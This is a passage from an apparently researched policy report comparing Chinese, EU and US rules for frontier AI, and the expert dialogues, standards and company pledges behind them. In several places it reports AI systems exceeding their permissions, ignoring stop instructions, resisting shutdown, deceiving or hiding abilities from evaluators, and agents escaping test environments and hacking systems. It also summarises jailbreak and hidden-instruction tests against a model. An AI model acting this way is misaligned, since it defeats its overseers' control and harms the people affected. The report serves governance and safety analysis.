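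The signatories' demands on the release of models became more specific. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. A legal agreement, rather than a voluntary promise, would require testing and possibly a delay for any model that reached a threshold. Trusted defenders would get access first so they could repair the flaws a model could find. Developers would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the most dangerous functions. For biology, the signatories suggested levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle pathogens, so that developers would not make the most serious decisions alone.

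The London signatories separately addressed open-weight models, which the Beijing signatories had not discussed by name. They considered a delay especially important for these models because nobody can recall them. They also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data. TC260 has recommended a similar measure for sensitive weapons-related data since 2024, but the London group also warned that filtering is "not a durable standalone solution" and may only slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

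The London text no longer contains the term "red line", a fixed share of research spending or a threat to exclude countries from markets. The spending demand had already softened in Venice, from a third of AI research budgets to a "significant fraction" of global spending. In both Beijing and Venice, the scientists had also aimed to prevent the development of some models. The London text instead proposes controls on who can use a finished model and when.

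The new focus probably makes agreement between governments easier. Beijing and Washington can both oppose a criminal who shuts down a hospital, but a ban on self-improving systems would restrict their own laboratories. The London signatories appealed to this common interest and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The drawback is that their most detailed proposals do little about a model that misbehaves inside a developer's own network.

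Contacts continued between meetings. In March 2026, Fynn Heide, who leads the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Yao's College of Artificial Intelligence for a joint safety seminar, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### The US–China digital economy dialogue in Beijing

Foreign experts could also meet Chinese colleagues at other events in 2025. Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment held an online dialogue in April, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held its annual conference in June. The eighth round of the US–China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy took place from 28 to 31 October. Unlike at IDAIS, most of the delegates worked on trade, chips, telecommunications or law.

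The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, convened the dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led 16 Chinese delegates, including the executive secretary of the national semiconductor association and two scholars from Xue's institute at Tsinghua. The dialogue covered AI as well as semiconductors, mobile networks and communication between the two governments.

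The delegates agreed that the Chinese word *anquan* does not correspond neatly to what Americans mean by AI security, which they said focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. They did not try to settle on one definition, but asked the governments to start talks on both safety and security. They thought compatible testing methods were a more realistic early goal than uniform standards.

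Their main recommendations on advanced AI were:

- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from pressures in the wider relationship.
- The two governments should promote red lines for AI safety at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

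The first recommendation would be the easiest to understand, but governments may be least willing to accept it because it would limit what their intelligence agencies may do, and an attacked country might not be able to prove who was responsible. The second depends on keeping AI risk separate from other disputes, as the Venice signatories had also requested. The October text does not keep them separate, because it also calls for looser controls on chips and on rare earths, the metals that China restricts in return.

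The delegates called official contacts "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and said expert talks were often the only working channel for detailed discussion. While they were in Beijing, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea. The two governments reopened talks on AI in 2026, as the delegates had urged, but this is weak evidence that the delegates influenced them, because the détente between Xi and Trump had already created an opening.

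### From a June seminar to two reports

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, chose a slower method than negotiating a statement over a few days. Its founders in 2022 included Alibaba, Tencent and CNCERT, the network emergency centre that later organised work on TC260's Framework 2.0. On 20 June 2025, the conference's AI committee brought more than 20 experts to Beijing to criticise the outline of a report on global AI governance, according to China Daily.

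Zeng Yi chaired the seminar and introduced the outline. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who leads the project with Zeng, and George Chen of the University of Hong Kong gave keynote speeches. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, spoke at the end. Other participants came from the World Intellectual Property Organization, German and Russian universities, Tencent and CAICT. They recommended rules that can adapt quickly and responses that vary with the level of risk. They also wanted the report to address developing countries' need for skills and infrastructure.

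The result was the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published that November. The writers proposed a system centred on the United Nations and used an appendix to match problems in AI governance with institutions from other fields. Four of the borrowings concern serious accidents or loss of control:

| Problem in AI | Borrowed model | Proposed use |
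|---|---|---|
| Countries classify risks differently | International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | A common system of risk categories |
| Few countries take part in joint tests of frontier risks | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Agreement on how to prevent AI from escaping control |
| Outsiders detect misuse of frontier models too late | Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident | Reports to other countries about dangerous models |
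| No country can handle an extreme crisis alone | The World Health Organization's emergency committees | Rapid joint action to stop experiments or deployments |

These comparisons help identify missing institutions, but each leaves out something that makes the original work or fail. The nuclear scale ranks events from one to seven, largely by their effects on people, the environment and safety barriers. AI has no equivalent of a radiation reading, so countries would first have to agree on what to measure. International inspectors check compliance with the chemical weapons convention, but the biological weapons convention has no inspectorate, so a treaty modelled on it could ban dangerous AI without any means of detecting violations.

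The health committees do not have the power to stop an experiment. They advise the World Health Organization's director-general, whose temporary recommendations do not bind governments. The proposed AI mechanism would be able to suspend hazardous research, halt a model's deployment and freeze funds, but the writers did not say who would give the order or how a government might appeal. They acknowledged that AI governance cannot simply copy older institutions.

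The first report is a poor guide to what its foreign contributors believe, because its writing group came from Zeng's institutes, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself, while most of the foreigners supplied comments or material. The report includes familiar Chinese diplomatic positions, such as a complaint about countries that use export controls and "technological blockades". Ó hÉigeartaigh, a British safety researcher, was willing to co-lead the project, but that doesn't mean he would have chosen every phrase.

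A second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), followed in November 2026. It is the first of a planned annual series and gives more space to evidence than the earlier report. It sorted risks into five areas and judged that crime, false information and failures in critical systems were already causing substantial harm. It placed catastrophic risks in a separate area because people still know little about what would trigger them, and it excluded military AI.

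On loss of control, the writers used test results as well as expert opinion. Researchers at Zeng's Beijing safety institute tested models in simulated operating systems and databases, and found that some exceeded their permissions or ignored a human instruction to stop. The writers also cited the incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models affected real systems during evaluations. They borrowed the five Beijing red lines as examples of abilities that call for preventive safeguards, and they also borrowed the London statement's warning about biological misuse.

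Their view of superintelligence was close to Zeng's. They wrote that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that people could keep such a system under control, and that developers should proceed cautiously until they had established adequate safety. This is weaker than a prohibition because they did not say who would decide when the evidence was sufficient.

The second report also grades the preparedness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries had laws and responsible agencies, but fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth had them for restricting what a deployed system may do. The grades measure what governments have published, so a country with good rules could score well without enforcing them.

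The writers now chose more modest models for cooperation. Countries could start with a common format for incident reports, based on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and hold joint exercises like the multinational outbreak exercise that health officials held in April 2026. Governments could recognise each other's test results later, once their methods were comparable. These steps are more practical than the 2025 plan because they need no new treaty, but without one a government is free to ignore a warning.

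### The same people, and what reached policy

One objection to these meetings is that people who already fear catastrophe invite others who share their fear. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, found "remarkable agreement" at the first Beijing meeting, according to Silicon UK. But agreement among invited guests is weak evidence of what most Chinese AI developers or officials think.

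The signatory lists on the IDAIS website partly support the objection. They name 47 people across the first three statements. Eleven of them signed all three, including two who run the Safe AI Forum, and 18 of the 25 Beijing signatories signed again in Venice. But new people also joined, including Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody from DeepSeek is on the lists, although the company soon became China's best-known developer of open-weight models.

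The October dialogue is better evidence that concern extends beyond this group. None of its 24 delegates appears on those IDAIS lists, yet they recommended red lines and a separate dialogue on loss of control. The agreement was not entirely independent, because two of the Chinese delegates worked at Xue's institute and may have brought the ideas from there, but people from the chip and insurance industries also accepted the wording.

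To influence policy, the experts' ideas also had to reach people outside the dialogues. Several later Chinese texts resemble the experts' statements, but the links vary in strength.

| Experts' text | Later Chinese text | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024: register models above thresholds of computing power or capability | Framework 1.0, September 2024: register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | The United States had adopted a reporting threshold for computing power in October 2023 |
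| Beijing, March 2024: no self-copying or power seeking | Framework 1.0: AI might copy itself and seek control | Researchers had discussed both dangers for years |
| Venice, September 2024: set early-warning thresholds | English launch document of CnAISDA, February 2025: "set early warning thresholds" | The Chinese version omits the thresholds |
| Shanghai, July 2025: models already undermine control | Framework 3.0, September 2026: models deceive evaluators and resist shutdown | TC260 cites industry reports |

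The link between the Venice and CnAISDA documents is the most convincing. They appeared five months apart and use nearly the same phrase, and Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu signed the first and helped to build the association behind the second. These experts carried an idea from one text to the other, but this was not a case of outsiders persuading the Chinese state.

The resemblance to Framework 1.0 matters more for policy, because TC260 writes for regulators and developers. Officials had heard the red lines in Beijing six months before TC260 published similar warnings and a similar registration proposal. But TC260 did not credit the scientists, and it could have taken the ideas from foreign governments or its own advisers.

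TC260 has not adopted the demands that would burden developers most. The Framework does not require companies to set aside a third of their research budgets for safety, or to wait for independent experts to approve a safety case before they continue training a model.

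## How Chinese and Western rules for AI developers compare

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the CAC, which can refuse. No Western government requires such clearance for a general-purpose model. But the Chinese test mainly covers what the chatbot says. The EU and several American states ask developers about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and then usually let the company decide whether to release the model.

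### Filing a model with the CAC

The interim rules of 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, its provider must assess its *anquan* and file it before launch. The Chinese word for filing suggests that the company merely informs the state, but the Asia Society describes the procedure as the primary clearance mechanism for these services. It has five main steps:

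1. The developer checks its training data for illegal and harmful content.
2. It builds sets of test questions, runs them on the model and scores the answers.
3. It submits a safety assessment report with its filing, a duty already present in the standard's 2024 forerunner, ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.
4. The CAC's provincial office examines the file and can question the model itself, and the national agency then decides.
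5. After launch, the provider monitors the service, tests it again after important updates, and reports illegal content to the authorities.

The company bases its assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). TC260 wrote the standard with help from dozens of organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but developers have little reason to ignore it because it supports the filing process.

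| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
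| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The risky questions cover 31 types of content. Eight violate "socialist core values", from inciting the overthrow of the state to pornography. Another nine involve discrimination, five involve commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven involve individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The developer must have at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and at least 20 on each of the others, and must update the question bank every month.

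The final test in the table stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every political question. The model has to answer nearly all of the test's questions, which cover subjects including China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs.

None of the 31 types covers a model that deceives its testers, copies itself or attacks a network. A catch-all item for other illegal content could include instructions for making a weapon, but the standard has no test of whether the instructions would work. The pass mark is also unsuitable for catastrophic risk, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for biased or offensive replies, but one correct recipe for a pathogen could cause a disaster.

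CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and agents

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models generate. They must add a visible or audible mark for users and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must look for the hidden mark and tell users when they find it. If the mark is missing but the file shows signs of being AI-generated, the platform must label the content as suspected AI output.

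The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new clause supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* it adds no new legal requirements. It mainly helps regulators by giving them a national law to cite when they write more detailed rules.

Chinese regulators have moved faster on particular products. Rules on humanlike AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require providers to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. Triggers for a compulsory security assessment include a service's launch, a major technical change, and reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to a University of Cologne blog. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?*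 that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents in their chatbots shortly before the rules took effect.

In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued policy opinions on agents in general, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The agencies want to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's permission, and decisions it may make alone. In sensitive industries, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies would mostly assess themselves.

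These opinions direct agencies' work but set no penalties for developers. Some of the detail is coming through standards. In June 2026 China published its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives each one a digital identity, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that twenty organisations, including Huawei and Tencent, issued a voluntary pact in November.

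Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Many Chinese experts think Americans who fear agents assume that the agents will have unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. This is a good argument about agents that stay within their permissions, but it is weaker for agents that resist shutdown, a behavior TC260 described four months later.

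### The European case for binding duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

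The best argument for a compute threshold is that it applies before anyone knows what a model can do. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute. The European duties would also cover a new model with no users, whose risk TC260's grading method could underestimate. Their supporters can also argue that precautions against a catastrophe should be legally binding, because voluntary promises can't be enforced.

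Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. By DeepSeek's published figures, training the base model behind its January 2025 release used only about a third of the computing power set as the European threshold, yet the model competed with the leading American systems. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it then has to show that the model is capable enough.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). It still does not approve models before release.

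### Published plans in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is based on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control.

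New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual audits by independent experts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Supporters of this approach can point out that legislators do not know which tests will be useful in two years, so a statute that sets pass marks could soon measure the wrong thing. A company can revise its published plan as the science changes. The plan also gives employees, journalists and rival laboratories specific commitments to check the company's conduct against, and a company that breaks them can be fined.

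Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as acceptable risk. A company could publish a modest plan, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model without breaking the law. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York, are also small for companies that earn billions.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to choose which partners, such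 as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access to improve their defences. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the government's answers and that developers have limited ability to challenge the NSA's decision because the evidence is classified.

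CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, does broader testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks CAISI examines. The Asia Society reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

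Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is the best example of what voluntary cooperation can achieve. Only people with access to weapons secrets can judge whether a model's answer would help a bomb-maker, and they cannot publish their questions in a national standard. A developer may also be more willing to show an unfinished model to officials who cannot block it. Supporters of the voluntary approach add that a licence might take months in a field where models change within weeks, and that large companies could withstand the delay more easily than new ones.

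A reckless developer can decline to take part in the arrangement, which also depends on current politics. In June 2026, for example, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations.

Congress is considering three alternatives, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would rely on evaluations and the power to block a dangerous model, without setting binding federal safety standards for developers.
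- **The MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest to a licence.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

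### Proposals to slow or cap AI's growth

On 30 November 2026, two leading American developers proposed restraints that go beyond any law now in force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

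Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested instead that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. On the same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" between governments on human control of AI.

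Anthropic can start restraining itself without anyone else's consent, but this may achieve little on its own. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

OpenAI's limit could be more effective if every leading laboratory adopted it, but they would have to agree on how to measure capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions and can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Europe's compute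 threshold has a similar problem, because any simple measure of capability encourages developers to make progress in ways it does not capture.

China has no binding rule that does what either company proposed. The scientist Zhou Bowen has proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should keep up with capability, which is close to OpenAI's idea.

### The same model under four systems

Suppose that early in 2027 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The model can work as an agent and is unusually good at finding software flaws. In some tests it seems to have recognised that it was being tested and hidden part of this ability. The company wants to sell it everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese developer with foreign customers is more likely than they are to face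 both Chinese and Western rules.

| | China | EU | California and New York | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | File with the CAC, pass the content tests and arrange labelling | Notify the Commission, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and, at least in California, a report on the new model | Nothing compulsory; early access by agreement |
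| Who tests, and for what | The developer, then the CAC, mainly for content | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code, for the four named risks | The developer, for catastrophic risk | CAISI and security agencies, if invited, mainly for cyber and weapons risks |
| Reports after an accident | Illegal content promptly; serious cybersecurity incidents usually within four hours | Serious incidents without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York | No general duty to report AI accidents |
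| Who can stop it | The CAC, before or after launch | The Commission, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | No state agency under these laws; the states can seek fines | No licensing body, but the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access |

China's filing standard does not test for the ability to find software flaws, so that ability would probably not delay the model there, but the model's answers about Chinese history and politics could. Question-and-answer tests would also be unlikely to show that the model hides abilities.

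The European code would require the company to investigate the concealment as a possible sign of loss of control and explain to the Commission why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. California would require it to publish a summary of its assessment. The company would not have to wait for official approval in either place.

Federal testers might learn the most about the model's hacking skill, because they could compare it with secret methods. But the company could refuse them access, or release the model after 30 days regardless of what they found.

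Suppose a customer asks an agent built on the model to speed up invoicing, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down for a day without hurting anyone. China would require the fastest report, under the CAC's general rules on cybersecurity incidents. Those rules grade incidents by effects such as outages and leaked data, so the report might include little about why the agent attacked a hospital. The European code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and longer for most other harms.

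California might not receive a report when a developer loses control of a model. Its law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The law focuses on the most dangerous behaviour but could leave out near misses that other developers might learn from.

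### Exceptions on both sides

The largest exception to the American preference for voluntary testing came ten days after the executive order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The Asia Society attributes the order on Fable 5 to fear that foreign adversaries and others could get around the model's safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that eleven days after the block, the administration was still debating how best to release the two models.

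The US government can therefore block much of a model's release without a licensing law, and it did so over a danger closer to a catastrophic risk than to a content problem. But export law is a crude safety tool because it restricts models based on who uses them rather than whether they are safe, and it gives developers no published test to pass.

China is preparing a similar power. In July 2026 officials and Chinese companies discussed export restrictions on advanced models, and in October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, where the model stays on the developer's servers. Because the aim is to keep valuable technology in China, even a harmless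 model could need permission.

China's testing also goes beyond the content risks that its filing standard focuses on. In February 2026, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported. TC260 has planned standards on loss of control since January 2025, according to Concordia AI. These standards could become part of the filing process, through which the CAC can already refuse a model. For now, a developer can meet the filing standard without taking CAICT's new tests.

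Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for every system to regulate. China's interim rules on generative AI exempt organisations that do not offer a service to the public, so a laboratory could use a powerful unreleased model to design its successor without filing anything with the CAC. But China's ethics measures of April 2026 require companies to have an ethics committee review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, according to AI Safety in China.

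This review requirement is stricter on paper than anything in American law, but the company's own committee may conduct the first review. Officials have not yet settled many of the details, including how reviewers should assess risk. The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether a committee can delay a project that its employer considers vital.

California covers internal use more explicitly. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its models in-house, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state, but it does not need permission to continue using the models.

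European law is less clear, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. If those lawyers are right, the Act's duties on developers would not apply during pre-release testing, when some of the most dangerous behaviour has appeared.

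Open-weight models pose a different problem for China because its filing system controls services, and people anywhere in the world can download a published model's weights without ever offering a service in China. Tech Policy Press found that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Beijing may introduce graded rules for these models.

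When the Chinese company Z.ai found in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at exploiting software flaws, it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the delay as its own decision. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk have the same safety duties whether the weights are open or closed. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market, but the order would not affect copies already downloaded.

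## Whether Chinese concern changes what developers do

Chinese developers have promised to manage extreme risks, but few publish evidence that they do. Sceptics conclude that official concern about catastrophe is mainly diplomacy, which gives China a voice in international talks while its companies compete on price and performance. Others think developers are beginning to act on their promises, following the path Western companies took about two years earlier. In this account, companies first make pledges, then a research laboratory writes a framework and tests models against it, and eventually a company delays a release for safety reasons.

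In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found evidence for both views. Chinese researchers were adopting risk-testing methods from abroad, but frontier safety remained a lower priority than economic growth.

### Company pledges and published policies

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to write their own. The 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments include three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI (a Beijing company that now trades as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and to "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

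*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a frontier safety policy. By December 2025 the American research organisation METR had counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, none of them by a Chinese company.

This is the sceptics' best evidence, but Western companies have a mixed record too. Five of the other 17 signatories had not published a policy either. A published policy also does not prove that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed five Western developers in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) and could not tell how far two of them had carried out their policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment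 to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the problem of acting without its competitors.

Chinese companies have made a separate set of promises at home. On 24 December 2024, 17 firms endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and MiniMax. According to Concordia AI, they promised to:

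- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, including by attacking them
- protect data more strongly
- secure the software and hardware that models run on
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and embodied AI.

The Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds than the Chinese ones do. A company can keep all six Chinese commitments without deciding how dangerous a model must be for the company to withhold it.

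CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples. That July it published brief summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company did. The alliance also revised the commitments, adding promises to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and to take part in international exchanges, and removing the references to agents and embodied AI.

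Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commented on their article that the new text was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other companies had just disclosed how they carried out the original promises. Concordia AI's account partly supports the comment, since the official website listed five new signatories, including ZTE and Vivo, beside the original 17. But outsiders cannot tell from the disclosures which tests DeepSeek ran or what it found.

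Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. The others may have done more than they disclosed. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results. Private tests can still change what a company releases, but regulators, customers and rivals cannot check the results.

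Some companies have done more since then. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* rated Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and reported that it had built some safety research into its products. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

### The Shanghai framework and its thresholds

The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It covers seven areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

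In each area, the framework uses the yellow and red lines that Zhou Bowen had proposed, which create three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

In biology, a model would cross a red line if it made harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. Before training, the developer would predict the model's abilities from its planned size and computing power. It would then test the finished model with questions on dangerous biological knowledge and laboratory research, and keep monitoring it after release. These questions measure what a model knows but are worse at showing whether an untrained person could use its answers in a real laboratory, so the developer still has to judge whether the model has crossed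 the line.

The laboratory tried the framework on 18 Chinese and foreign models, and none crossed a red line. No model reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

Those results are from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They show that a major Chinese laboratory can test for loss of control and is willing to publish what it finds. Elmgren and colleagues considered the work a significant step, but Chinese testing far less mature than British and American testing. The gap in testing between the laboratory and the companies is larger. According to a review of more than 40 Chinese and American policy documents, cited by Zhang and colleagues, Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically.

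### What outside testers found

Outside tests can show how a model behaves, regardless of what its developer has promised. In July 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, published one of the most detailed tests, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

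CAISI then tested the model's safeguards:

- **Openly malicious requests.** The testers sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals.
- **Attack work without an openly malicious purpose.** On ten tasks that required the model to build working attacks on browser software, it never refused.
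- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.
- **Hijacking.** The testers hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks took control of GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent.

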